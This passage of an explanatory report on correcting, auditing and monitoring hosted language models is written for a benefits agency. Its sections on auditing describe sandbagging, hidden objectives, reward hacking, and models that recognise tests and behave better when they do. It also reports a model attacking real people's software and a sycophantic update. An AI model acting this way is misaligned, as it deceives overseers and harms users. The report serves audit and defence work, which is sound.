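Here k is the key, the list of numbers that reaches the matrix when the model reads the subject's name. Meng and colleagues average it over many short texts that end with the name. The value v is the output that would make the model give the new answer. They find it with a search that rewards the new answer and penalises changes in how the model describes the subject generally. Wk is the matrix's present output for the key, so v − Wk is the change they want. C summarises the keys that occur in ordinary text, and they estimate it from Wikipedia. It equals KKᵀ, where K is a table with one such key in each column and Kᵀ is the same table with its columns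 turned into rows. C⁻¹ is the inverse of C, the matrix that undoes it.

The formula gives the change to W that makes the new key return exactly v while disturbing the outputs for ordinary keys as little as possible. If D is the change, it must satisfy Dk = v − Wk. The total squared disturbance to the other outputs is the sum of the squared entries of DK. Minimising that sum under this condition gives D = u(C⁻¹k)ᵀ for some column u, and the condition then fixes u as (v − Wk) divided by the number kᵀC⁻¹k. Every row of D is a multiple of the same row, which makes D a rank-one matrix and gives the method its name, Rank-One Model Editing (ROME).

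A case with two numbers in each list is small enough to work by hand. Let W and C both be the identity matrix, which returns any list unchanged, and let k = (1, 0) and v = (0, 1). At present Wk = (1, 0), so the change wanted is v − Wk = (−1, 1). The row (C⁻¹k)ᵀ is (1, 0), and the divisor is 1. Multiplying the column (−1, 1) by the row (1, 0) gives a grid with rows (−1, 0) and (1, 0), and adding this to the identity gives

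W′ = [0 0; 1 1],

with the semicolon separating the rows. The edited key now returns (0, 1), as intended. The key (0, 1), which has nothing in common with the edited one, still returns (0, 1).

But the edit also unintentionally changes the output for related keys. The key (0.6, 0.8) returned (0.6, 0.8) before the edit and now returns (0, 1.4). It overlaps with the edited key by 0.6, so its output shifts by 60 per cent of the change. If the model represents the time to appeal and the time to send in documents with similar keys, correcting one will shift the other.

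C is meant to limit this spillover. Suppose keys in the direction of (0.6, 0.8) were common in ordinary text, so that C was ten times as large in that direction as at right angles to it. The related key would then take on only about 9 per cent of the change, but a key in the rarer direction, (0.8, −0.6), would take on 118 per cent instead of 80. An edit can therefore show little spillover on everyday text and still cause problems in unusual cases, which are often the ones that end in an appeal.

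On a standard set of 10,000 facts, GPT-2 XL gave the target answer 22.2 per cent of the time before editing with ROME and 99.8 per cent after. Meng and colleagues presented ROME mainly as a way to study how models store facts, and noted that it changes one fact at a time and in one direction only. A model taught that the Space Needle is in Paris will not necessarily name it when asked for landmarks there. The formula also requires access to the weights, so the agency could not apply it to its hosted model.

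### Why edits did worse under realistic tests

Later work has shown that success rates near 100 per cent depended heavily on how researchers tested the edits. Yang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Mirage of Model Editing*, assembled 19,249 questions from three established collections. One record pairs the question "To whom was Grete Stern married?" with the answer Horacio Coppola, a photographer. It also includes a reworded question about who her spouse was, and an unrelated question about a London clock tower to check whether the edit has changed anything else. The researchers tried six editing methods on three models with 7 or 8 billion weights, using only questions that the model had previously answered wrongly.

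In the usual tests, edits made one at a time succeeded about 96 per cent of the time on average. When Llama 2, one of the three models tested, answered as it would in practice, the rate was 38.5 per cent, and the average across all three models was almost the same.

Much of the difference came from a practice called teacher forcing. As the edited model produces its answer, the test supplies the correct preceding words at each step, even if the model would have written something else. This prevents one wrong word from leading to another, but in real use the correct words aren't available. The usual tests also cut off the answer at the length of the correct one. In a separate experiment on Llama 3, the success rate of the rank-one method fell from 95.4 to 47.8 per cent once the model, rather than the test, determined where the answer ended. Some edited models gave the right answer and then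 repeated it, went off topic or contradicted it. Asked when April Fools' Day ends at noon, one answered, "April 1st ends at noon on April 2nd". A letter could similarly give 28 days in one sentence and 14 in the next.

When the researchers made 1,000 edits one after another, the average success rate fell sharply to 9.3 per cent. (The paper's text gives that figure for every method except the best one, but its table shows that the average includes the best one.) The best method, a form of fine-tuning, succeeded 40.5 per cent of the time, and the other five averaged about 3 per cent. The rank-one method succeeded 0.1 per cent of the time on each model.

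The edits also damaged unrelated knowledge. After editing, the models gave their original answers to only 21.3 per cent of unrelated questions on average, and one method, GRACE, raised that average. GRACE stores its edits in an added module and preserved every unrelated answer, but it got about 2 per cent of the corrections right. Fine-tuning made the most corrections but preserved between 0.4 and 20.4 per cent of the unrelated answers, depending on the model. In another experiment, the researchers made 100 edits in five batches and retested the first batch after each new one. Its success rate fell sharply as new edits undid old ones.

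These models are small and old by now, but newer work has found related problems. *Revisiting Parameter-Based Knowledge Editing in Large Language Models* (2026) also says that the standard tests leak the answer, and it proposes testing what the model writes freely after 1, 10 and 100 successive edits. *CRANE* tested edits on models that write out their reasoning before they answer. Some edits destroyed the format of the reasoning, and these came from the methods that changed the weights deeply enough to generalise. In other cases, the model wrote that the new fact contradicted information it already had, and it rejected the edit.

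Most of this research concerns facts, but an organisation may want to change behaviour, such as when a model asks for help. *Human Interventions as Labels* (2026) trained such changes into agents (models that carry out tasks in several steps) from five model families. It compared training only the layers that seemed to cause the behaviour with training all layers. On Qwen2.5-3B, the narrow method passed every criterion and the broad one failed. On OLMo-3-7B, the results were reversed, and on Gemma 2, the narrow method produced an agent that never asked for help. On Phi-4, the narrow method's outcome depended on the random seed, the arbitrary starting number for a run. A vendor's assurance that a method worked on its previous model is therefore weak evidence that it will work on the next one.

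Yang and colleagues studied only methods that change or extend the weights, and they acknowledge that supplying the information in the request may work better. That is the obvious choice for the agency. Editing the weights would be worth considering if the correct law took up too much of each request, or if the model kept contradicting it.

### Unlearning

Unlearning is meant to remove the influence of particular training material while preserving everything else. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) calls the material to remove the forget data and the material to preserve the retain data. In a typical method, further training makes the model less likely to reproduce the forget data, with checks on its performance on the retain data. People have used unlearning for copyrighted text, private information and dangerous knowledge. It requires access to the weights and usually to the material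 itself. A filter, or an instruction to behave as if the model did not know something, can substitute for unlearning without changing the weights, but the knowledge remains in the model.

The agency might want this if it had fine-tuned a model on old case files and later learned that one of them held a claimant's medical history, which she had a legal right to have corrected or removed. The agency could easily confirm that the model no longer answered a direct question about her illness, but would find it much harder to show that nothing in the model still depended on her file.

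*On the Recoverability of Private Information Unlearning in Large Language Models* (2026) describes three common tests of unlearning. TOFU has questions about invented authors, which are useful because the model can have learned about them only from the test's own material. MUSE uses news articles and the Harry Potter books, and WMDP has multiple-choice questions about hazardous subjects. The paper also reports that supposedly forgotten knowledge can often be recovered, for example by training the model on related text.

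Two studies from August 2026 made the tests stricter. *Leak-Resistant Unlearning* (Qian, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses questions that take several steps of reasoning. A model that will not name a claimant's illness might still identify which claimants at a given address need transport to a dialysis unit. The study tests six unlearning methods on three models and also tries to recover the knowledge after its removal. *Stress Testing Unlearning Algorithms* (Diamant, Glazer and Fetaya, 2026) extends WMDP with attempts to force out the removed information and with harmless questions close to the removed subject, since a method that erases too broadly might also have removed the answers to those. Older tests did neither, so a method could pass them even if it left the information recoverable or erased too much.

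Asking a model a simple question about a subject doesn't show whether it lacks the information or is refusing to discuss it. Someone who needs the information removed, not just hidden, has to ask for evidence from tests that question the model indirectly and try to recover the information.

### Training without the material

A developer can leave something out of training so that it doesn't have to be removed later. This requires the training data, the computing power and the time to produce another version. A customer cannot do this to a vendor's model and may not learn that the vendor has done it.

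In October 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot announced such a change to its open-weight model Kimi K3.1 Pro. AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model as fears grow* (2026) reported the decision in the context of growing fear of AI-assisted hacking. Constantin's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026) reports that the company removed material about cyberattacks from the training to limit misuse and to avoid pushing the limits of what freely available models can do. Constantin adds that nobody can recall an open model once people have downloaded it. On Moonshot's own test of exploiting real software flaws, the released model solved 81 per cent of the tasks, while a version trained with the cyberattack material left in solved 90.5 per cent.

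The older Kimi K3 had solved 33.3 per cent, so the new training would have added about 57 percentage points, and leaving out the cyberattack material removed fewer than 10 of them. According to Maier (2026), in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, the new model has the same base as K3 and differs mainly in its later training, which used much more computing power and covered hundreds of kinds of task. If Moonshot made its cuts only at that stage, the base would have kept whatever it had already learned about hacking, which would partly explain why the cuts had so little effect. General programming skill probably explains much of the rest, since someone who can find and fix a flaw knows a good deal about how to exploit it.

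Comparing the two versions still gives better evidence than most vendors provide, because it isolates the effect of the missing material. A benefits agency could ask its vendor for a smaller comparison of this kind, with results on the same cases before and after a change.

### An acceptance test for an edit

The agency needs a way to decide whether to accept a change, whoever makes it. Researchers have already defined most of what it should measure. *ROSE* (2026) formally defines three common measures. Reliability is the share of edits after which the model gives the intended output on the exact case edited. Generality is the same share measured on rewordings of that case, and locality is the extent to which unrelated answers stay the same. Yang and colleagues also list portability, which is whether the model can reason with the new fact. The agency also needs to know whether the correction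 lasts.

Suppose that claimants have 28 days to appeal but only 14 days to send in missing documents. The test could then look like this.

| Check | What the agency runs | What counts as a failure |
|---|---|---|
| Target case | Case files that used to produce the wrong deadline | Any appeal period other than 28 days, anywhere in the letter |
| Rewordings | The same facts in other words and another order, some with an old letter in the file that says 14 days | The old period returns |
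| Consequences | A decision dated 3 March, and a claimant who asks whether she can still appeal on day 20 | A last date of 17 March instead of 31 March, or a statement that she is too late |
| Unrelated behaviour | Letters about missing documents, letters on housing costs, and the paired files that differ only in the claimant's name | 28 days to send documents, or a new fault in the reasons, tone or equal treatment |
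| Persistence | The whole set again after another edit or a new model version | A case that used to pass now fails |

The agency should also run the cases on the old version, so that it can tell which faults the edit caused. It should give the model the same instructions it uses in practice and have the model write each letter in full. The agency should run each case several times, because the model's choice of words is partly random.

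The number of cases matters as much as their variety. If 300 representative letters contain no errors, the agency can be 95 per cent confident that the true error rate is below about 1 per cent, but that could still mean nearly 10,000 errors in a million letters a year. If 3,000 letters contain no errors, the limit falls to about one in 1,000, or 1,000 letters a year. Software can search the drafts for deadlines, but a person has to judge the reasons and the tone. At two minutes a letter, reading all 3,000 would take 100 hours, so the agency might have software check every draft and staff read a few hundred.

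The agency should keep some of the cases secret from whoever makes the change. Kutasov and colleagues' results show how a model can learn to pass a test while the wider fault remains, and a vendor that trained on all of the agency's cases could cause this unintentionally. The agency should also write down the pass marks beforehand. Otherwise, once the deadline is right, it will be tempted to excuse a few odd letters about housing costs.

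The agency might begin with the easiest change, adding a line to the model's instructions that reads, "Claimants have 28 days." The model now gives the right appeal period in the target cases and rewordings, and it correctly calculates the date as 31 March. But in some letters it also gives claimants 28 days to send in their documents. A claimant who relied on that could lose her benefit, so the edit fails. The agency rewrites the line to say that the 28 days apply only to appeals and that documents are due within 14, then reruns the whole test, including the cases that passed. If the faults continue, it can supply the text of the regulation with each request. If that doesn't work either, it would need the vendor's help.

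Suppose the second version passes. The agency can start using it, but will have to repeat the test when the model changes, and may have little time to do so. On 11 June 2026 OpenAI told customers that it would remove the original GPT-5 on 11 December. The company promises at least six months' notice for generally available models, except where safety or compliance requires faster removal, but may give only about two weeks for preview models. The agency can give the replacement model the same instruction, though the new model may follow it differently. A correction made by fine-tuning is lost with the old model, and the agency would have to find another way to make it.

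## Auditing a model

An acceptance test shows whether one correction worked. An audit tests a broader claim about the model, and its result may have to convince people who trust neither the agency nor the vendor. An examiner can test the claim that two claimants who differ only in name get the same reasons and the same account of their rights, whereas "the model is fair" is too vague to test. The claim should also name the model version, the standing instructions and the types of letter it covers, since a result for housing letters in May is weak evidence about disability letters in December.

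### From the claim to the follow-up

The access an auditor needs depends on the claim they are checking. Black-box access is enough to compare letters, but an auditor would need outside-the-box access to check that the vendor deletes case files after 30 days.

The agency could run the test with changed names on 1,000 closed case files. The two letters in a pair will differ somewhat even if the name has no effect, so the agency should also run each original file twice to measure that variation. Software can compare the dates, the sums and the rights mentioned. A caseworker who cannot see the names could then pick the letter in each pair that explains the decision more fully. If names had no effect, letters from each group of names would be picked about 500 times, and a split of 540 to 460 or wider would occur only about 1 per cent of the time.

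With that split, the finding would be that letters to one group explain decisions slightly less fully, in this version of the model, with these instructions and on files like these. It would not identify the cause. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) recommends that auditors let the company correct factual errors but not influence the conclusions. It also recommends that each finding state the conditions under which it holds and lapse automatically when they change, because an accurate conclusion about an AI system can become misleading within days or weeks. For the agency, a new model version or a rewritten instruction would be such a change.

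In the follow-up, the agency corrects the fault or stops using the model for the affected letters, reviews letters it has already sent, and repeats the test on different files.

### What each kind of access can reveal

In 2024 Casper and colleagues described which tests each kind of access allows. They place grey-box access between black-box and white-box access. It gives an auditor some internal information, such as the probability the model assigned to each possible next word.

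| Access | Tests it allows | What an auditor of the benefits letters might find |
|---|---|---|
| Black-box | Test cases; hostile inputs that people write or software finds by trial and error | Claimants with some names get shorter explanations |
| Grey-box | Searches guided by the model's probabilities | The model wrote "28 days", but "14 days" was almost as likely |
| White-box | Searches guided by gradients; changes to internal activity; interpretability; fine-tuning | An odd phrase in a claimant's statement makes the model leave out the right to appeal |
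| Outside-the-box | Review of training data, methods, code and the vendor's own test results | Some training examples rest on a repealed law |

The main argument for deeper access is that a model can receive a practically unlimited number of inputs, and an auditor with black-box access has to guess which ones might cause trouble. An auditor who can calculate gradients, which measure how a small change in the input or the weights would alter the output, can use software to move step by step towards an input that makes the model fail. Casper and colleagues say that black-box methods are unreliable for finding failures that ordinary test sets miss, such as backdoors, which are hidden triggers that switch a model to different behaviour.

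Black-box results can also mislead, because a system may pass simple statistical tests for discrimination and still reason in a biased way. The vendor's documents help an auditor even without the weights. If the vendor's internal tests had found that the model confuses time limits, an auditor who read the results would know to check for that error.

Casper and colleagues conclude that nobody can interpret an audit properly without knowing what access the auditor had. When they wrote, the publicly known outside audits of leading proprietary systems had relied on black-box access and a few documents. Google told the European Union in 2021 that there would always be better ways to verify an AI system's performance than direct access to its source code, such as auditing its inputs and outputs. Casper and colleagues call this claim unsubstantiated. Several experiments have since tested how much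 deeper access helps.

### Looking for faults that a model conceals

Researchers can test how good auditors are by planting a fault in a model and asking them to find it without telling them what it is. Marks, Treutlein and colleagues ran an influential test of this kind in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025). They trained a model to seek high scores from the software that graded its answers in training, even by exploiting the grader's mistakes, and then trained it to conceal this objective. Three of the four teams that investigated the model found the objective (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, *AuditBench*, 2026). Those three had the model's weights and training data, while the fourth had only black-box access.

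This favours deeper access, but only one team lacked it. Because the winners had both the weights and the data, their success does not show which mattered more. *AI Deception* (2025), a survey that draws on the experiment, divides such audits into searching the training data, questioning the model and examining its internals. It describes combining them as a largely unsolved problem.

The model in that game did have something wrong with it, so a team that suspected a problem was bound to be right. Real auditors must also recognise a sound model. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) included this task in its experiment. Sandbagging means doing worse on a test than one could, for example to hide a dangerous ability. A "red team" prepared five models. Two sandbagged unless the input contained a secret trigger. The other three were honest, though two of them had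 distracting habits such as using double negatives or switching languages. A "blue team" of three or four people then had 160 person-hours to work out which models were sandbagging. They had the weights and could examine internal activity, but at first they were not allowed to train the models.

The blue team classified only one of the five models correctly. It suspected all three honest models and said it was confident that only Cedar, which was sandbagging, was fit for release. The red team had trained Cedar to imitate the answers of a real, weaker model, so its mistakes looked natural. When asked to count the musical instruments in a list that included five trombones and four chairs, Cedar produced a plausible but muddled count and answered 8 instead of 11. Tools that read internal activity pointed to deception in one of the sandbagging models. However, they also gave false alarms, which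 the red team had provoked with double negatives, and the blue team did not trust the tools enough to rely on them.

In a second phase, the blue team had another 80 person-hours and could train the models. Training Cedar on a single correct answer brought out its full ability, and the team caught it. They also cleared one honest model but became less suspicious of the other sandbagging model, and they finished with two right out of five. Later analysis suggested that they would probably have caught the other sandbagging model too, given time to train it on the relevant task. The same training sometimes improved honest models, so it was better at removing sandbagging than at detecting it. A customer that only wants a model's full ability may not need to know whether it was hidden. The study had only one blue team, so it cannot give a reliable success rate. Taylor and colleagues also warn that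 faults tied to a secret trigger may be easier to remove than faults that arise on their own.

An auditor can run this kind of training test through a vendor's fine-tuning service without seeing the weights. OpenAI's decision to close its service to customers therefore also removes a way to examine its models.

*AuditBench* covers far more cases by replacing the human auditors with an AI agent. Sheshadri and colleagues planted 14 behaviours, including flattery and a hidden preference for Russia's geopolitical interests. They planted each behaviour in two ways and used two kinds of training to stop the models disclosing it, which produced 56 models. The agent investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools and could make ten guesses at the end of each run. When it could only use ordinary chat, one of its guesses was right in 35.5 per cent of runs. The best tool raised this to 58 per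 cent. With this tool, a second model wrote many varied openings, and the model being audited continued them as plain text, outside its usual role as an assistant.

The tools for reading or changing internal activity did worse than this. On the models that were easiest to audit, they raised the average from 40.2 to 46.9 per cent. On models with the stronger training against confession, they made the agent slightly less successful than chat alone, partly because it followed false leads from noisy readings. On the hardest group of models, no tool of any kind improved on chat by more than 2.1 percentage points.

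One planted fault shows why the method of questioning matters. The model gave only positive feedback to researchers from Anthropic and behaved normally with everyone else. The agent rarely found this by chatting with the model. When another tool had the model write the user's side of a conversation, it produced users who said they worked at Anthropic. With that clue, the agent found the fault in 15 of 16 runs on one version of the model and 14 of 16 on another. If the agency's model wrote fuller explanations to claimants who mentioned a lawyer, an auditor would need a similar clue or luck to find it.

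These results partly support Google's view, since skilful questioning beat the available methods of looking inside the model. But an auditor with white-box access can also question the model. The most successful tools require control over the exact text that reaches the model, which a vendor's ordinary interface may not allow. The agency might then be limited to the chat that succeeded about a third of the time. Questioning may not stay ahead, either. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, report that agents with their newer tool for reading internal activity beat the alternatives in an automated audit of a deliberately misaligned model, and could succeed without the model's training data.

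### What a clean result says about rare failures

Most of the faults that matter to claimants are mistakes that nobody is hiding, and an auditor finds those by checking enough letters. If the true failure rate is p and the letters are independent trials, the chance of seeing no failures in n letters is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95 per cent upper bound is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5 per cent:

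(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

The 3 appears because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. For 3,000 letters, the limit is 0.1 per cent, or 1,000 bad letters in a million, the same as in the acceptance test. If the model did get one letter in 1,000 wrong, about one in 20 tests of this size would find no errors.

A single failure among the 3,000 would raise the bound to about 4.7/3,000, or nearly 1,600 letters a year. To lower the bound to 10 letters a year, the agency would have to check 300,000 letters, almost four months' output, and find no failures. The test is also very likely to miss a serious but rare fault. If 10 letters in a million told claimants to repay money they did not owe, 97 per cent of 3,000-letter samples would contain none of those letters.

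The bound holds only if the trials are independent. If the agency ran 100 case files 30 times each, it would have 3,000 letters, but a fault that depends on the facts of a case would appear in all 30 letters for that case or in none. For such a fault, the agency has only 100 independent trials, so the bound is about 3 per cent, or 30,000 letters a year.

The sample must also resemble the letters the agency will send. Suppose 1 per cent of claimants have someone else managing their benefits. A random sample of 3,000 would include about 30 of them. Even if all 30 letters are clean, the failure rate within that group could still be nearly 10 per cent, so almost all of the 1,000 bad letters could go to those 10,000 people. The agency can test 3,000 letters from that group alone, which would reduce the upper bound on bad letters there to about 10. However, random sampling gives no assurance about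 an input that someone has designed to make the model fail, such as a document with hidden instructions.

The calculation assumes the checkers notice every fault. If they notice only four in five, the bound rises from 1,000 letters to 1,250. The bound applies only to the model, settings and instructions that the agency tested.

### Models that recognise a test

A bound from test letters is useful only if the model behaves the same way in tests and in use. Newer models often notice signs of a test. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), from the UK's AI Security Institute, says that several of the properties that let people monitor AI systems are weakening. A Chinese news report on the work, 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), says that in 96 per cent of runs of one pre-release test by the institute, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated. Google's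 Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that the evaluators were reading it.

A model may consider whether it is being tested and still behave as it otherwise would. A small experiment in the blog post *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) suggests that this is changing. The task offered an obvious way to cheat. Claude Fable 5.2, which is closely related to Mythos 5.2, cheated in 34 per cent of attempts, but in only 7 per cent when the instructions began with a sentence saying that the task belonged to a benchmark of agents' behaviour. With the same sentence, the previous version's rate fell only from 57 to 53 per cent. The work took a couple of days and measured the effect on a single task, and peralice calls it very tentative.

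In its own audits, Anthropic measures whether its models recognise that they are being tested. An AI investigator examines the tested model's internal activity, and another model scores how far awareness of the test seems to have shaped the tested model's behaviour. cheema (2026) reports in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* that readings from 43 per cent of the transcripts for Mythos 5.2 linked this awareness to a concrete choice, compared with 32 to 36 per cent for three earlier models. cheema objects that Anthropic does not estimate how much the awareness changed the model's behaviour, or whether it made the behaviour better or worse. Without these estimates, readers know that the audit is less reliable than it looks but cannot adjust for it.

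Good behaviour in a test has therefore become weaker evidence, but bad behaviour is still informative. During a test by AISI in July 2026, the earlier Claude Mythos 5 tried to attack the software of real people who had no part in the exercise. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) found in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* that the model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. They advise evaluators to treat such behaviour as important evidence even when the model's reasoning mentions a simulation.

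The agency is in a better position than most evaluators because it has real cases. A closed file with a changed name looks like any other, whereas a model can easily recognise an invented claimant called Jane Test. The agency can send such files among the day's ordinary requests and hold back the resulting letters. It can also repeat peralice's comparison by labelling half of the files as tests and checking whether the model writes better letters for those. A wrong deadline is usually an honest mistake, which should appear whether or not the model recognises the test. Whether it recognises the test matters more for faults like the unequal explanations, if the model takes more care when its reasoning mentions a fairness test.

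### Reading internal activity

An auditor who can read a model's internal activity may detect that the model recognizes a test even when it doesn't mention this. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues do this with two copies of the model. One turns a list of numbers from inside the original model into a plain-language description, and the other tries to reconstruct the numbers from that description. Training rewards the pair when the reconstruction is close, so the description has to contain much of the information in the numbers. Anthropic used this tool to examine Claude Opus 4.6 before release and found cases in which the model represented the situation as a test without saying so.

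The training does not directly reward descriptions for being true or easy to understand. A well-written description can be wrong, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked important descriptions by other methods.

Lindsey explains that Anthropic's interpretability team now concentrates on tools like this partly because its earlier aim, a full understanding of a model's mechanisms, proved difficult. Another reason is that Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, so people who read only its text may miss more. Translating internal activity into text is also proving workable. Anthropic already runs monitors based on it, but Lindsey's team does not consider the tools reliable enough to be a primary safeguard. Google DeepMind's interpretability team made a similar move towards practical problems a year earlier, as it explained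 in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*.

An auditor with these tools could report internal signs that the model recognized a test in, say, 12 of 500 letters, and then compare those letters with the rest. No auditor can yet certify that a model has no hidden aims. The agency cannot use these tools on its hosted model.

### Levels of assurance

Two audits can reach the same conclusion from very different amounts of evidence. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to indicate how much confidence an audit justifies. Their scheme covers "frontier" systems, defined as those no more than a year behind the state of the art, and the companies that build them. It might not cover an agency that uses an older, cheaper model.

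At the lower levels, auditors depend more on what the company gives them, and their conclusions mainly cover a particular system. AAL-1 matches current best practice, and Brundage and colleagues recommend it as the baseline for frontier AI. AAL-2, their near-term goal for the most advanced companies, requires more non-public information, less reliance on the company's statements and a broader review of risks across the company. At AAL-4, auditors could rule out that the company had deceived them about anything significant. Neither AAL-3 nor AAL-4 is yet feasible, technically or organisationally.

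The auditors would check the company's claims and compare its practices with its own policies, regulations and industry best practice. They would look at misuse, unintended behaviour, information security and wider social effects such as addiction to AI. The scheme covers the whole company because a model can cause harm even if the company uses it only internally, and because good test results provide little reassurance if someone can steal the model or the customers' data.

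The level matters most when the agency cannot check a claim itself. Suppose an auditor reports that the vendor deletes case files on time. If the auditor only read the deletion policy and interviewed a manager, the agency has learned that the vendor has a policy. Searching the vendor's storage and backups for old requests chosen by the auditor would also give the agency evidence of whether the vendor follows it. The agency can tell which kind of check was done if the report includes the level and methods.

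### Who should do the audit

The agency can itself test equal treatment, deadlines and the accuracy of reasons. It has the case files, caseworkers who know the law and all the access these tests require, and an outside auditor would struggle to run them without its help. But a claimant's lawyer may not trust the agency to mark its own letters. An independent examiner should therefore choose some of the cases, keep them secret from the agency's staff and the vendor, and have other people mark a sample of the letters again.

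The agency needs an independent auditor with deeper access to find out whether the vendor's filters treat some files differently, whether training has left the model with a concealed behaviour, and who has read the claimants' data. Taylor and colleagues' blue team misjudged three out of five models even with access to the weights. Few agencies could do better, and a vendor could hardly give that access to every customer that wanted it. It makes more sense for one well-equipped auditor to examine the model and report to all the customers, although any mistake in the audit would then affect them all.

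Whoever pays an auditor may influence the result. A vendor can choose an auditor known for leniency, and an auditor that hopes for more work from the vendor has a reason to be lenient. When developers give outsiders non-public information today, they can strongly influence when the assessment happens, what it covers and what the outsiders may publish. Brundage and colleagues recommend that auditors disclose their financial ties, that standard terms prevent companies from shopping for a favourable auditor, and that people wait before moving between the industry and audit work. They also want urgent work on ways of paying auditors that make them less dependent on the companies they examine.

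Finding enough competent auditors is another problem. These audits require expertise in AI evaluation, safety, security and governance that a single firm may not have, so Brundage and colleagues suggest that firms form consortia and subcontract. They also propose accrediting auditors and creating a body to oversee them, modelled on the one that oversees the auditors of American public companies. Several of the people who wrote the proposal work for organisations that evaluate AI systems and could gain from the demand it would create. The comparison with accounting is still sensible, because financial auditors have long examined confidential records under strict terms.

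Even an excellent report on the vendor's model would not cover the agency's own instructions and case files, so the agency would still have to run its thousand pairs of letters. It should also check that the report covers the version it uses and that the findings are still valid.

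## Testing from outside whether the model has changed

The benefits agency's audit results stop applying when the vendor changes the model or how it runs, and the vendor may not announce the change. The agency can check for changes by resending the same requests and comparing the answers.

### How a model changes under the same name

The most obvious change is a new version. Vendors often sell a model under a general name that points to the newest version, so the agency could use the same name in March and May and get different weights. The vendor can also alter the text it places ahead of the customer's instructions. In 2025 this happened three times to the version of xAI's Grok model that runs on the social network X. xAI blamed two of the incidents on rogue employees and one on a bad update, according to *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025).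 The vendor might also adopt a stricter filter, which could block letters that used to pass.

Some changes save money. A company can store each weight with fewer digits, which is called quantization. The compressed model needs less memory and often runs faster, but the rounding slightly changes the probability of each next word. A company can also route some requests to a cheaper or less busy model. Switching to a substitute model after a filter blocks a request is also a form of routing, and it can be hard to see. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* explains that when Claude Opus 4.8 stood in for Claude Fable 5 in Anthropic's coding tool, Claude Code, the tool recorded this in a separate log entry and not in the answer, so independent testers had to search the logs to find out which model they had tested. Finally, the machines or software running the model can develop faults.

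A customer can guard against some of this by asking for a dated release, such as gpt-4o-2024-08-06, instead of the general name. This should keep the weights the same until the vendor retires that release, but it does not normally freeze the filters, the processors or the software that picks each word. The customer also has to trust the vendor about the weights, and there is some evidence that this trust is reasonable. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues checked 19 OpenAI models hourly, including that release of GPT-4o, and found no sign of a change. They did find two suspected changes among four models on Microsoft's Azure, one of them to GPT-4o.

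### Changes that vendors have documented

A model can change and change back within a week, as GPT-4o did in April 2025. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says that the company began releasing an update to the model in ChatGPT on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. The updated model was so eager to please that it validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. Late on Sunday night OpenAI changed the model's instructions to limit the damage, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. Someone who tested ChatGPT every Wednesday would have missed the update.

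OpenAI's standard evaluations of the update looked good before release, and the small group of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but the company's release checks included no test for flattery, and it went ahead. It did not announce the update in advance because it expected the effect to be subtle.

Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues*, published in September 2025, describes three faults that made its models perform worse without any change to their weights. The first began on 5 August, when about 0.8 per cent of requests to Claude Sonnet 4 went to servers meant for much longer inputs. On 29 August, a routine change to how Anthropic spread work across its servers increased the misrouting, which reached 16 per cent of requests in the worst hour, on 31 August. About 30 per cent of Claude Code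 users had at least one message misrouted. Some had many, because follow-up requests tended to return to the same wrong server.

On 25 August, a wrong setting on some servers began putting Thai or Chinese characters into answers to English questions. At about the same time, new code exposed a fault in other software that sometimes removed the most probable next word from consideration. Anthropic fixed or reversed most of this between 2 and 16 September. Its evaluations had missed the problems, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. Privacy rules also limited which conversations its engineers could read.

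Fixing the version would not have protected a customer from any of these faults. At the initial misrouting rate of 0.8 per cent, about 22 of the benefits agency's letters each day would have come from the wrong servers. The choice of supplier mattered more than the version. Misrouting peaked at 0.18 per cent of Sonnet 4 requests on Amazon's service and stayed below 0.0004 per cent on Google's, and the strange characters did not appear on either.

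A similar episode followed in 2026, this time involving changes to Claude Code and two related products. On 4 March Anthropic reduced the default amount of reasoning, and on 26 March it introduced a bug that made the tool forget its earlier reasoning. On 16 April it added an instruction to keep answers short. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* says that weeks of internal testing had revealed no harm from the instruction, but a broader set of tests later showed a 3 per cent drop on one evaluation. Anthropic had reversed all three changes by 20 April. The changes did not affect customers who reached the models directly, as the agency does.

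### Comparing two sets of answers

A single changed answer doesn't prove that a model has changed, because models choose their words partly at random. Even with the randomness turned off, the same model can give different answers. Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025) tested this with two open-weight models and 100 prompts in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*. The answers from commercial services never exactly matched those from the same models on the researchers' own machines, probably because of differences in hardware and software.

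A tester therefore has to compare many answers from the service with many from a reference. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024) developed an inexpensive way to do this in *Model Equality Testing*. The tester first fixes a set of prompts. Gao and colleagues asked the model to continue 25 short Wikipedia passages in five languages. The tester then collects about ten answers per prompt from the service and ten from the reference.

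If the model is open-weight, the tester can run a copy as the reference. The agency has no copy of its hosted model, so it would use answers it saved from the same service at the time of the audit. It could then tell whether the model had changed since the audit, but not whether the audited model was the one the vendor advertised.

The next step is to measure the distance between the two sets. Software takes two answers to the same prompt and counts the positions at which they have the same token. If A is the average count over many such pairs, the distance is

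D = A(old, old) + A(new, new) − 2 × A(old, new)

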